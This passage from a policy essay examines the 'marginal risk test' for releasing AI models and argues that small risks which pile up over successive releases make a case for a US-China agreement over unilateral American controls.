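Defenders of the marginal risk test can reply that refusing one release would not stop the total from rising. If Chinese developers were going to publish equally capable models anyway, attackers would be about as dangerous even if an American company kept its own model private. And if security teams used each new model to fix flaws faster, the damage might not rise by 5% each time, and could even fall.

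The first reply depends on the assumption that other developers would have gone ahead anyway. Developers learn from one another's published models and sometimes release their own because a competitor has done so. Holding back one model might therefore delay several later ones, and a test of that model alone would not measure this benefit.

A government could deal with part of the problem by comparing each new model with the best one already available, and also comparing the best available model with what people had on a fixed date, such as January 2026. If the second comparison showed that the total risk had become unacceptable, stopping the next American release would not be enough, because the Chinese models would remain available and Chinese developers could keep publishing better ones. The accumulation of small risks is thus a better argument for an agreement with China than for a US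 control alone.
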